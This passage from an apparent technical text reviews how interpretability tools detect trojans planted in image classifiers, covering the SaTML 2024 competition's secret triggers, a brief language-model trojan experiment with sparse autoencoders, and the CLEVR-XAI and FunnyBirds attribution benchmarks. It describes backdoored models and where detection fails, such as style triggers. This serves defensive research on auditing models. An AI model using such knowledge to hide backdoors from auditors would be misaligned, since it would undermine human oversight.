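None of the tools reliably revealed a style trigger. The nine tools averaged 14 per cent, barely above chance. The highest score for any style trojan was 45 per cent, for TABOR on jellybeans, but Casper and colleagues suspect that some of TABOR's scores on styles are coincidences. People had to choose an option, and the noise may have looked a little more like the jellybean picture than the others.

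Weak trojans can't explain the poor results on styles, since the four style trojans changed the label in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. A more likely reason for some tools is that they produce a small patch, while a style covers the whole image. This applies to adversarial patches, both RFLA tools and SNAFUE. However, the feature visualisations fill the whole image, and TABOR could cover it with its uniform mask, yet neither did convincingly better.

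*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) suggests that current techniques have great difficulty showing a style in a way people can interpret, that style triggers may be too hard for survey participants to recognise, or both. The 2023 surveys didn't include a control that would separate these conjectures. Experimenters could show people photographs that carry the jaguar style and ask them to choose from the same eight options. If most people chose correctly, the tools would be at fault, but if they didn't, even a perfect reconstruction would have failed.

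### CLIP in place of people

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tried answering the questions automatically with CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. For each question, they took the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the tool's image and each of the eight options, multiplied it by a constant c, and applied a softmax to get CLIP's confidence in each option. They embedded the options with the text network for the natural features and with the image network for the other trojans.

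CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 6 and 21 per cent, depending on the tool. Its confidence exceeded 50 per cent in only 10 of the 108 combinations of tool and trojan, all with the clownfish, apple or sandwich trojan. More than half of the human participants chose the right answer in 24 of the 108. For the fork, CLIP's confidence never exceeded 5 per cent, although 98 per cent of people identified it in RFLA-Perturb's images.

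The experimenters didn't test why people did better than CLIP. Part of the reason may be that people saw all ten images at once, while CLIP judged them one at a time and the experimenters averaged its confidence (except for the inner neurons, where they took its most confident judgement). If three images clearly show an apple and seven are noise, a person will answer "apple". But if CLIP is 90 per cent confident in "apple" for each of the three and 5 per cent for each of the seven, its average is only about 31 per cent.

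The confidence also depends on the constant c. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for the right option and 0.25 for each of the other seven. With c = 100, the confidence is 96 per cent, and with c = 10 it is 19 per cent, even though CLIP ranks the right option first in both cases. The share of images for which CLIP ranked the right option first would have been easier to compare with the human results.

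Synthetic images may also differ too much from CLIP's training images. This can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP also did poorly on SNAFUE's images, which are real photographs.

In a separate trial, Casper and colleagues had a captioning model describe SNAFUE's photographs and asked ChatGPT what the captions had in common. This worked when the photographs shared cats or children, but ChatGPT found no common theme when they shared a pattern of parallel stripes. A person was clearly better overall. The models in both trials are now several years old, so these results are weak evidence about how well a current model would do as a judge.

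### The answer is on the list

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice can make a failed method look successful. An image only has to resemble the trigger more than it resembles the seven other options, which is a much lower standard than being recognisable. A yellowish blur could lead someone to choose a smiley over seven less yellow options, but nobody would think of a smiley from the blur alone.

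People also often did much worse than chance. In 26 of the 108 combinations of tool and trojan, no more than 5 per cent of people chose the right answer, whereas even guessing would produce about one such result. The images must have drawn people towards a particular wrong option, so the correction for guessing is only a rough guide to how many recognised a trigger. These results are worse for an auditor than ordinary failures, because people who are guessing may know it, whereas people misled by an image may not realise they are wrong.

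Someone auditing a real model has no list. SNAFUE gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It scored 77 per cent on the natural features in the survey, but when an entrant in the 2024 competition used it to find four secret natural-feature triggers without a list, he named only one. One of his wrong guesses was boxing gloves, for a trojan with the target class "punching bag". The drop is large, although four trojans are too few for a precise comparison, and three of the four secret triggers were less effective than most of the original ones.

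A wrong answer in this test isn't always a false finding. The model might have learned to associate boxing gloves with punching bags in its ordinary training. The optimisation looks for anything that produces the target class, and the planted trigger may be only one of several features that do. When Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on an ordinary classifier in 2022, they found hundreds of such associations. For example, pasting a cat into a picture of an envelope tended to make the model output "carton". A survey that accepts only the planted trigger would count such an association as an error.

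The unplanted associations were mostly between similar classes. In 100 searches for patches that would make clothing look like vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one of the 1,000 selected photographs worked on at least half of the source pictures. One planted association linked forks and cicadas, which are just as unrelated. Yet 71 per cent of people identified the fork from SNAFUE's images, probably because planted associations are unusually strong.

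An auditor wouldn't know the target class either, and would have to run each tool on all 1,000 classes and, at ten images per class, look at 10,000 images. Most classes would have no trojan, but the tools would return images for them anyway, as Guo and colleagues found with clean models. The experiment doesn't measure how often people would think they saw a trigger in such images. To measure this, the experimenters could include classes without a trojan, let people describe what they see in their own words, and accept "nothing in particular" as an answer.

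## The 2024 competition to find four secret trojans

Casper and colleagues planted four trojans in their ResNet-50 in addition to the other twelve. They kept the triggers of these four secret and used them in a competition at SaTML 2024, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants knew each target class and knew that each trigger was an object that occurs naturally in photographs, but they had no list of possible triggers. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers, and the entrants behind both had compared the trojaned network with a clean one.

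### Two challenges on one network

In the first challenge, entrants tried to beat the 49 per cent that people had scored on the twelve known trojans when shown images from all nine tools. Entrants submitted their code and ten images or captions for each trojan, which the organisers showed to 100 people in the same eight-option format.

The second challenge was to name the secret triggers "by any means necessary". Each entrant had one guess per trojan, and everyone who named a trigger correctly shared $1,000, according to the organisers' web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

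Four entrants, each with a new method, competed in both challenges. A fifth, Nguyen, entered only the second and used SNAFUE, the search through real photographs.

### Prototype Generation and FEUD

Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, is a form of feature visualisation. It optimises an image's pixels directly, without a generator or a Fourier representation, and applies random geometric transformations to reduce noise. Its priors are deliberately weak, so that what appears in the image is more likely to come from the model. The method also rewards variety among the images, because the trojan may be only one of many features of a class.

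Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the target logit tended to bring out the strong natural features of the class and obscure subtler ones, such as trojans. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but their results still showed the problem. They doubt that the method would be practical for finding trojans at scale.

FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has three stages:

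1. Optimise a patch that makes the model output the target class, much as the adversarial patch method does. Extra penalties discourage noise, low contrast and resemblance to the target class.
2. Use a captioning tool built on CLIP to describe the patch in words.
3. Give the patch and the caption to a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, which redraws the patch as a more natural picture.

Moore and Shriver's code uses five reference pictures of the target class for the resemblance penalty. Its default patch is 64 pixels wide, the same as the planted patches, but an auditor of an unknown model wouldn't know what size to match.

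The second and third stages can make a rough patch much easier to recognise, but they can also turn a wrong guess into a convincing picture. The caption for the smiley was "there is a yellow object with a face on it", which is nearly right. The caption for the apple trojan was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", and only 3 per cent of people then chose the apple, far fewer than would have by chance.

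### TextCAVs

Nicolson's TextCAVs method (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) starts from words instead of images. A user types "fork", and the method estimates how strongly that concept pushes the model towards the label "cicada".

CLIP gives pictures and text comparable embeddings, but the classifier under test has its own activations and can't take text as input. The method therefore needs a way to convert from one to the other. It trains two linear maps: h, from CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's activations, and g, from the activations back to the embeddings. For a picture with CLIP embedding e and classifier activations a, the first part of the training loss is

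‖h(e) − a‖² + ‖g(a) − e‖²

This part can only use pictures, since a piece of text has no activations in the classifier. The second part adds text by requiring a round trip to end where it began:

‖h(g(a)) − a‖ + ‖g(h(e)) − e‖ + ‖g(h(t)) − t‖

Here t is the CLIP embedding of a text. The last term discourages h from losing information about the text but doesn't guarantee that the vector for "fork" is near the activations for pictures of forks. For that, the method relies on CLIP representing the word and the pictures similarly.

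After training, h converts the embedding of any word c into a concept vector v_c. The model's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative, which is how fast the logit of class k rises as the activations move in the direction of v_c:

S = (gradient of the logit with respect to the activations) · v_c

Nicolson and colleagues use the layer just before the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so the gradient is the class's weights w_k, and S = w_k · v_c. For example, if the layer had only two activations, the "cicada" weights were (0.5, 2) and the "fork" vector was (0.1, 0.6), the sensitivity would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.25. The calculation doesn't use an image, so testing another word takes almost no time.

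A language model generated a long list of words related to the ImageNet classes. Nicolson ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each one than an ordinary pretrained network was, and submitted the top five for each target class.

### RFLA-Gen2

RFLA-Gen2, by a team at the South Korean university UNIST, extends RFLA-Gen, which fine-tunes an image generator to produce patches. Its loss rewards patches that make the trojaned network output the target class and penalises patches that resemble that class. The team could then choose the most effective patches from several training runs.

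The main addition is a comparison with a clean network, which the team used to find classes that the trojaned network had started to confuse with the target class. For example, a model that has learned to associate spoons with lawn mowers may also start to confuse other spoon-like objects with lawn mowers. For natural-feature trojans, the team checked whether the network assigned the generated trigger to one of these classes. A patch that the network labels "wooden spoon" would be a good candidate if the network also confuses wooden spoons with lawn mowers.

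### What the entrants found

The table gives each entry's guesses, as Casper and colleagues list them in the competition report. The column headings give the target class, then the trigger and its success rate.

| Entry | Lawn mower (spoon, 24%) | Drum (carrot, 32%) | Coho salmon (chair, 18%) | Punching bag (potted plant, 40%) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |
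| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |

These results are impressive because nobody is likely to guess "carrot" for a drum by luck. The weakest trigger wasn't the hardest to find. Four of the five entries named the chair, which worked on 18 per cent of pictures, while three named the potted plant, which worked on 40 per cent. The organisers had to decide how close a guess needed to be, and they accepted "flowerpot" but not "Christmas tree".

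RFLA-Gen2 also won the first challenge and set a new record. FEUD came second, followed by TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. Reese and colleagues report FEUD's score on each trojan, and these average about 45 per cent, so RFLA-Gen2 must have been the only entry to beat 49 per cent.

FEUD averaged 59 per cent on patches and 63 per cent on natural features. The adversarial patch method, the model for FEUD's first stage, had averaged 48 and 25 per cent in 2023. The large gain on natural features suggests that redrawing the patch helps people recognise objects, but the extra penalties in FEUD's first stage may also have contributed. Showing the unrefined patches to a different group of people would separate the two effects.

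### Why a clean model helps so much

A search for anything that produces the label "drum" also finds things the network learned to associate with drums during ordinary training. This may be why SNAFUE led to a barrel and FEUD led to a basket.

TextCAVs has the same difficulty when it ranks words for a single model. When Nicolson and colleagues applied it to an ordinary ResNet-50, the highest-ranked concepts for "bullfrog" were almost all frogs, toads and turtles. A planted smiley would have to outrank these concepts to appear near the top.

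Subtracting the clean network's sensitivities removes most of this competition. Suppose the "drum" logit has a sensitivity to "barrel" of 0.9 in both networks, and a sensitivity to "carrot" of 0.5 in the trojaned network and 0 in the clean one. Before subtraction, "barrel" ranks above "carrot" in the trojaned network. After subtraction, "barrel" scores 0 and "carrot" scores 0.5. Subtraction also removes any error in the CLIP conversion that affects both networks equally.

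The competition suited subtraction unusually well. The organisers had fine-tuned the network only briefly, on the kind of data it had already learned from, so it learned little besides the trojans.

The two entries that used a clean model identified eight triggers out of eight, and the other three identified seven out of twelve. That fits the explanation, but five entries are too few to establish it. RFLA-Gen2 also had a strong starting point, since 71 per cent of people had chosen the right answer from RFLA-Gen's images of the known natural features.

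Comparing ordinary predictions might have revealed some of the triggers without any interpretability tool. Two of RFLA-Gen2's guesses, "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", are names of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each class. If the spoon trigger worked on 24 per cent of the wooden spoons, the network would label about 12 of those 50 pictures "lawn mower". This mistake would appear in a table of the network's most frequent errors, and it is odd enough that an engineer might notice it even without a clean model for comparison. The check would be a useful baseline for natural-feature trojans, although it couldn't reveal a planted patch such as the smiley.

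### When an auditor would have a clean model

The comparison is easiest when a supplier fine-tunes a public model and the auditor can download the original. A company that audits its own model may have saved a copy from before the training stage it suspects. In both cases, the comparison only covers what changed between the two versions. If the earlier version already contained the trojan, subtraction would remove the evidence along with everything else the models share.

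An auditor who receives a model trained from scratch has no earlier version to use. Training a substitute requires suitable data, a large budget and some assurance that the data aren't poisoned too. Even an actual earlier version is less useful if the later training taught the model a new task. Fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier to read X-rays, for example, would change its response to thousands of features on purpose, and a trojan would be one difference among many.

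Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on language models in which having a clean model for comparison wasn't enough to detect a trojan. The experimenters used two question-answering models, one clean and one with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large set, on every layer of both models. They then compared which features were active on neutral words, such as a year, in texts with and without the trigger. If an autoencoder had learned a feature for the trojan, the overlap between the two sets of features should have been lower in the trojaned model than in the clean one.

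The overlap was lower in several layers. But a test with a harmless control word, "talkative", showed that the overlap fell for harmless texts too, so the difference between the models wasn't evidence of a trojan feature. The experiment covered only one pair of models, and Reese and colleagues note that autoencoders might still learn such features.

### What the entrants already knew

The entrants knew the target class, so they didn't have to check all 1,000 classes. TextCAVs could check them all with fairly little compute, by calculating the difference in sensitivity for every pair of class and word and listing the largest differences. The competition didn't require such a search, so its results don't show how many false alarms the list would contain.

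The entrants also knew that the triggers were natural features, which ruled out patches and styles. They could practise on twelve solved examples in the same network, and the four with natural-feature triggers would have shown them roughly what kind of object to expect.

The scores in the first challenge are harder to interpret because entrants knew the right answers before they submitted their images and could adjust their settings until the images resembled the triggers. The organisers checked that the code reproduced the images, but that doesn't show how many settings an entrant had tried. UNIST (2024) attributes its team's success partly to meticulously adjusting hyperparameters, the settings that control training. This is normal in a competition, but an auditor has no known answers to adjust the settings against, so the secret triggers are a better test in this respect.

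The two challenges also measure different things. Experts identified all four secret triggers with TextCAVs, which came third in the survey, and three with Prototype Generation, which came last. Survey participants had the help of eight answer options, but they saw a fixed set of images or words and couldn't investigate further. An expert can try new words in TextCAVs, or paste a picture of a carrot into other photographs to see whether the model outputs "drum". The second challenge therefore tested each method together with a skilled and motivated user. That is closer to a real audit, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the success was due to the method.

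### Style trojans remain unsolved

FEUD averaged 12.5 per cent on the style trojans, the same as guessing. Its captions never mentioned the style. For the jaguar trojan, whose target class is a breed of dog, the caption described a dog standing in grass. For the elephant skin trojan, whose target is ice cream, it described a plate of food. FEUD's first stage seems to have recovered features of the target class despite the penalty against them.

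Casper and colleagues conclude that people can now find patch and natural-feature trojans with these tools, but that style trojans "remain elusive". Three of the four new methods had an obvious disadvantage with style trojans, because FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 produce patches and the word list for TextCAVs came from ImageNet's classes, which are mostly objects. TextCAVs could easily test phrases such as "wood grain" or "covered in jellybeans". If the trojaned network were much more sensitive to them than the clean one, the word list would be the main obstacle. Later that year, members of the UNIST team addressed style trojans in a conference talk, *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI* (Yun, Jung and colleagues, 2024).

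### TextCAVs on chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a flaw that is closer to the hospital timestamp than to a trojan. They trained two classifiers on a large collection of chest X-rays. For one classifier, they removed every patient who had a collapsed lung (atelectasis) but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. All the labels stayed correct, but the classifier could use the device as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung.

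The biased model's AUROC for atelectasis was 0.68 on ordinary test images and 0.81 on test images with the same bias as its training data. This supports the assumption that the model had learned the shortcut. A hospital that tested it on similarly biased data would have overestimated its accuracy.

Nicolson and colleagues used 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as concepts and examined the 50 to which the atelectasis output was most sensitive. In the biased model, 44 of the 50 referred to support devices and 2 were relevant to atelectasis. In the standard model, 13 referred to devices and 28 were relevant.

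The standard model's 13 sentences show why a comparison is useful even when the flaw is this obvious. Nicolson and colleagues couldn't tell whether these sentences reflect a real association in ordinary hospital data, errors in the conversion from CLIP, or noise in the gradients. An auditor who found 20 such sentences in an unfamiliar model would need to know that 13 is normal before deciding whether to worry. But the experimenters had a standard model for comparison only because they had created the bias themselves and still had the data from the patients they had removed.

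### Later competitions

Since 2024, related competitions have used other kinds of model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition, also at SaTML, in which entrants had to identify triggers hidden in time-series forecasting models.

Members of the team behind RFLA-Gen2 have moved on to language models. In March 2026 they were part of a group that came second in a SaTML challenge to reduce the effect of trojans, according to UNIST. Their method combines several models, stores weights at lower precision and looks for unusual weights, without prior knowledge of the attack. It can weaken a trojan without identifying its trigger.

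## FunnyBirds: generated birds whose parts can be removed

Most of the trojans in the earlier tests had a single cause, which a tool either revealed or missed. Ordinary classifications usually depend on several features, so an engineer also needs to know which of them matter most. In 2023 Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth built *FunnyBirds*, a collection of computer-drawn birds, to test whether explanations identify the most important features correctly. A program can redraw each bird without a part such as the beak or tail. The experimenters measure how much the model's output changes when a part is removed, and compare this with the importance that an explanation gives the part.

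### Objects, outlines and shadows

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used generated test images before FunnyBirds did in 2023. In this benchmark, a network answers questions about scenes of three to ten simple objects on a grey surface. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the attribution map is checked against the outline of that sphere. One score is the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside the outline. On simple questions, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.85, integrated gradients 0.71, the plain gradient 0.49 and Grad-CAM 0.09.

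Arras and colleagues tried many settings for each method on the benchmark itself and reported the best. The choice of settings sometimes made a large difference. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.27 with a black reference image and 0.71 with a grey one. The method multiplies by the difference from the reference, so a grey reference gives the grey background zero attribution whether or not the network uses the background. Some of the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with the network.

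The answer key also has a gap, because an object's influence can extend beyond its outline. The sphere casts a shadow, and a network could use the shadow to work out the object's shape. A map that correctly marked the shadow would then lose points. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this and say they kept the shadows for realistic lighting. They also scored the methods on questions about colour alone, where the evidence can only be on the object itself. The best method's score hardly changed (0.87 instead of 0.85), which suggests that shadows mattered little. But this check relies on saliency maps, whose accuracy is in doubt. A more direct check would be to redraw the scene without the shadow and see whether the network's answer changes.

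The right outline also depends on the task. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) reuses the CLEVR-XAI scenes for a model that has to recognise which material most of the objects share. One object covers about 2.3 per cent of the picture, and all the objects together cover about 16.2 per cent. Because the task involves all the objects, scoring this model's maps against only one would count most of the correct marks as errors.

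### Fifty species with interchangeable parts

Every bird in *FunnyBirds* starts as the same plain body, and a program adds a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. There are 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings, which allow 2,592 combinations. Hesse and colleagues chose 50 of these at random as the species a model must tell apart. The program also varies the lighting and viewpoint and scatters objects in the background. It produced 50,000 training images and 500 test images, on which a human expert was right 97.4 per cent of the time.

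A common problem with deletion tests is that the altered pictures are unlike the images the model was trained on. To avoid this, the experimenters removed between zero and five random parts from the birds in half of the training images. An incomplete bird can fit several species. If only the beak and eyes remain, for example, about four other species will fit on average. The training treats every species that has all the remaining parts as an equally good answer. Because the model has been trained on birds with missing beaks, a fall in the logit when the beak is removed should reflect the loss of the information the beak provided.

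*FunnyBirds* tests every explanation method on the same trained model, unlike tests that retrain the model after deleting the pixels a method ranks highest. But this model is trained to cope with missing parts, which makes it unusually robust and may lead it to rely on more parts than a classifier trained only on complete birds would.

Redrawing the bird partly solves the shadow problem. When the program leaves out a wing, any shadow the wing cast presumably disappears too, so the measured effect of removing the wing includes the effect of removing its shadow. But when scoring an explanation, the benchmark counts only the attribution within the wing's outline, which it widens by a few pixels to include the edges.

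### Turning an explanation into part importances

Saliency maps score pixels, while other tools return boxes or example pictures. To compare them, Hesse and colleagues wrote two "interface functions" for each type of explanation. PI gives every part an importance score, and P lists the parts that the explanation marks as important.

For a saliency map, PI adds up the attribution inside each part's outline, and P lists the parts that have more than t per cent of the map's total. If the wings have 45 per cent of the attribution, the beak 30 and everything else less than 10, then with t = 10 P lists the wings and the beak. The benchmark chooses the t that best balances listing too few parts against listing too many, which an auditor couldn't do without an answer key.

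Some explanations don't contain enough information for both functions. The version of LIME in this test only marks regions as important or unimportant, so PI is undefined. The published table enters zeros for the missing scores, so LIME's overall score of about 0.3 results from those zeros and isn't evidence of poor performance. Hesse and colleagues also warn that there may be no single correct way to write an interface function, and they advise caution in comparing different types of explanation.

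Adding up the attribution within each part favours large parts, so a map that was equally bright everywhere would rank the parts by size. If the model happened to rely most on large parts, this map would do well on the importance ranking without containing any information about the model. Casper and colleagues used an edge detector as a baseline in their trojan test to reveal undeserved high scores of this kind. *FunnyBirds* has no comparable baseline, which makes its middling scores hard to interpret.

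### Completeness, correctness and contrastivity

The benchmark scores explanations from 0 to 1 on each of three qualities. A complete explanation includes everything the model needs, a correct one ranks the parts correctly by importance, and a contrastive one changes in the right way when it explains a different class.

Four tests contribute to completeness:

- The controlled synthetic data check uses the fact that the designers know which sets of parts are enough to identify a species. The score is the share of the best-matching set that the explanation lists as important.
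- In the preservation check, the program removes every part except the important ones. The score is the share of birds whose label stays the same.
- In the deletion check, it removes the important parts instead, and the score is the share of birds whose label changes.
- Distractibility measures whether the explanation leaves out the things that the model ignores.

The formula for distractibility is

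D = 1 − average over birds of |P ∩ U| / |U|

U is the set of bird parts and background objects that each lower the target logit by less than 5 per cent when removed alone. If U has eight members and the explanation lists two of them as important, D is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 for that bird.

The completeness score is the average of D and the mean of the first three results, so an explanation can't score well by including everything. An explanation that marked the whole picture as important would pass the first three tests almost perfectly, but its D would be 0, so its completeness would be about 0.5.

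The test of correctness is single deletion. The program removes each part in turn, records how far the logit falls, and compares the order of these drops with the order of the importance scores:

SD = 1/2 + 1/(2N) · Σ ρ

N is the number of birds, and ρ is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings for each bird. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

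Suppose that removing the beak lowers the logit by 4, the wings by 3, the eyes by 2, the feet by 1 and the tail by 0.5. An explanation ranks the parts as wings, beak, eyes, tail, feet. The eyes are in the right place and the other four parts are each one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. With five parts and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

and the single-deletion score for this bird is 0.5 + 0.8/2 = 0.9. A score of 0.5 means that the two rankings have no relation to each other.

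Only the order counts, so swapping the feet and tail, whose effects are only 0.5 apart, lowers the explanation's score as much as swapping the beak and wings. When several parts have almost no effect, their true order may be largely noise, and even a good explanation will lose points on them.

The contrastivity test compares two explanations of the same picture. Suppose a bird has the beak and tail of species A and the wings and feet of species B. The tool explains the logit for A and the logit for B. The explanation for A should give the beak and tail more importance than the explanation for B does, and the explanation for B should give more to the wings and feet. Each correct comparison earns half a point. The test leaves out birds for which the model's logits don't respond in this way.

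### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested six general methods on each of three networks. They also tested two methods made for vision transformers and four networks whose design makes them easier to explain. The overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. The table leaves out LIME because it has missing scores. RISE covers the picture with many random masks and records how the output changes.

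| Method | VGG16, overall | ResNet-50, overall | Vision transformer, overall | VGG16, correctness | ResNet-50, correctness | Vision transformer, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
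| Input × gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

BagNet, one of the four specially designed networks, had the highest overall score, 0.90. It examines small patches of the picture separately and adds up the evidence from each, so a map of those contributions is close to a description of how it works. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this is why it scored so well.

Integrated gradients had the best average among the general methods, about 0.83. It came third on correctness, averaging 0.64 behind RISE (0.69) and Grad-CAM (0.67), so its overall lead came from the other two qualities. An engineer who wants to know which part matters most would choose a different tool from one who wants a list of everything that matters.

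Correctness was weak throughout. The highest score, 0.79 for RISE on the vision transformer, corresponds to a Spearman correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be able to find the important areas but not rank them, or that a map with one number per location may be too simple to describe the model. The near-ties among unimportant parts could be a third reason.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the network. Grad-CAM was first on VGG16 but fourth of the five on the vision transformer. RISE was well ahead of input × gradient on two networks and slightly behind it on ResNet-50. Small gaps are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Retraining VGG16 with a different seed changed the overall score for input × gradient by 0.023, which is more than Grad-CAM's lead of 0.01 on that network.

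Taking absolute values of integrated gradients slightly improved completeness but reduced contrastivity, from 0.91 to 0.74 on the vision transformer. As in the earlier harvester example, absolute values can make evidence against a class look like evidence for it.

### Prototypes that show the wrong part

Because the annotations are complete, researchers can also test how sensible an explanation would seem to a person without running a survey. ProtoPNet, another of the specially designed networks, explains a label by matching patches of the picture with patches of training images, called prototypes. Ideally, a user would learn that the bird's tail looks like the tail of a known species.

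Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 such patches from test images. Only 510 shared a part with the matching prototype, so in nearly half of the cases the network might be comparing a beak with a wing, or with nothing recognisable. Of all the patches, 26.3 per cent overlapped none of the five parts. Another 18.5 per cent contained four or five, and a patch that large would share a part with almost any prototype that shows a bird. If all of these are among the 510 matches, only 325 matches were more specific.

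ProtoPNet's correctness score was 0.24, which corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about −0.5. Hesse and colleagues attribute its poor results to badly placed patches and to similarities that make little sense to people. But randomly placed patches should score near 0.5, and 0.24 means the explanations tended to rank the parts backwards. The interface function may be partly responsible. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, note that another group later modified the scoring for prototype networks, and they take a similar approach when comparing several such networks on the birds.

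A second tailored test examined a counterfactual explanation method, which swaps patches between two pictures until the model changes its label. For the swaps to make sense to a person, they should exchange matching parts, such as a beak for a beak. When two birds had the same viewpoint and differed in about four parts, the method made an average of 2.75 swaps per pair that did not involve the same part in both pictures. In one example, it exchanged the area around an eye for a piece of neck.

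### When parts don't act independently

Single deletion and distractibility both treat the effect of removing one part as that part's true importance. This works if the parts act independently, but it can fail badly if they don't.

Suppose a species' logit gets 8 points if the bird has the right beak, the right tail, or both, and 1 point if it has the right wings. A complete bird gets 9.

| Removed | Fall in the logit |
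|---|---|
| Beak | 0 |
| Tail | 0 |
| Wings | 1 |
| Beak and tail | 8 |

Because either the beak or the tail is enough on its own, the benchmark ranks the wings first and ties the beak and tail for last, even though those two together account for almost the whole logit.

An explanation that used Shapley values would split the 8 points equally between the beak and the tail, giving each 4, and would give the wings 1. This seems a fair description of the model. But the ranking is the exact reverse of the benchmark's, so the explanation's single-deletion score on these three parts would be 0, the worst possible. Distractibility would also penalize the explanation for calling the beak or the tail important, while the deletion check would reward it for listing them, because that check removes both at once.

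The opposite error occurs if the 8 points require both parts. Removing either part then takes away all 8, so the two separate effects add up to 16, twice what the parts contribute together. This error matters less in *FunnyBirds* because the beak and tail still rank above the wings.

The dataset's design makes the first kind of interaction likely. With 9 × 6 = 54 combinations of tail and wings for only 50 species, about 40 per cent of the species should have a unique combination. A model could identify these without looking at the beak, eyes or feet. The incomplete birds in the training set also reward a model for recognising a species from whatever parts remain. The published scores don't show how often this changed the ranking of the parts.

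Hesse and colleagues anticipate the objection and put "ground truth" in quotation marks when they define it. They argue that only the model itself gives a perfect account of its causal structure, and that this account is too complex to understand, so an explanation has to be a simplified approximation. Their approximation assumes that the model processes each part individually, as earlier single-deletion tests also did. Since most existing methods score each feature separately, they think it isn't yet sensible to test explanations on anything beyond individual parts.

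This is a good argument for simplifying, but it doesn't establish that single deletions are the right simplification. Shapley values also give one number per part, and in the example they rank the parts differently. A method that removed each part in turn would get a perfect single-deletion score by repeating the benchmark's measurement. A low score therefore shows that an explanation disagrees with single deletions, which is weaker evidence against it than disagreement with the model's true reasons would be.

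*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a broader test for language models, the linear datamodeling score. Experimenters remove arbitrary sets of inputs and check whether their summed attributions predict the relative size of the effect. *FunnyBirds* would suit this test well because five parts have only 32 subsets, the program can draw all of them, and the model was already trained on birds with any number of parts missing. In the example, the Shapley values would correctly predict an 8-point drop from removing the beak and tail together, while the single deletions would predict no drop.

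### From drawn birds to photographs

Results on drawn birds may not apply to photographs, where objects have no neat set of five parts and the background may help to identify them. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism for control, and recommend using it together with tests on natural images. When they added photographic backgrounds and textures on the parts, the models learned to ignore both and the results hardly changed, but the birds still had the same five kinds of part.

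The same group's later work on ImageNet provides better evidence. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) divides each photograph into 16 patches, blanks out one patch at a time and compares the fall in the logit with the attribution inside that patch. It first fine-tunes the network on photographs, half of which have one random patch missing, so that blank patches are not new inputs. The score is again a Spearman correlation, but it is not rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the next table converts the bird scores back to correlations. The results for the four general methods are from ResNet-50.

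| Method | Birds | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B-cos network | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Input × gradient | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The main findings also hold on photographs. BagNet is again far ahead, the B-cos network (another specially designed model) is second, and the general methods score poorly. Hesse and colleagues list scores on both the generated birds and the photographs for 19 general methods and variants, and the rank correlation between the two lists works out at about 0.67.

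They also ran the more usual incremental-deletion test on ImageNet, which removes more and more of each picture. Its rank correlation with the patch test is only about 0.37. In this comparison, the ranking depended more on how things were removed than on whether the pictures were drawings or photographs. The agreement between birds and photographs is less impressive than it looks, because many of the 19 methods are variants of the same few, and both tests assume that pieces of a picture act independently.

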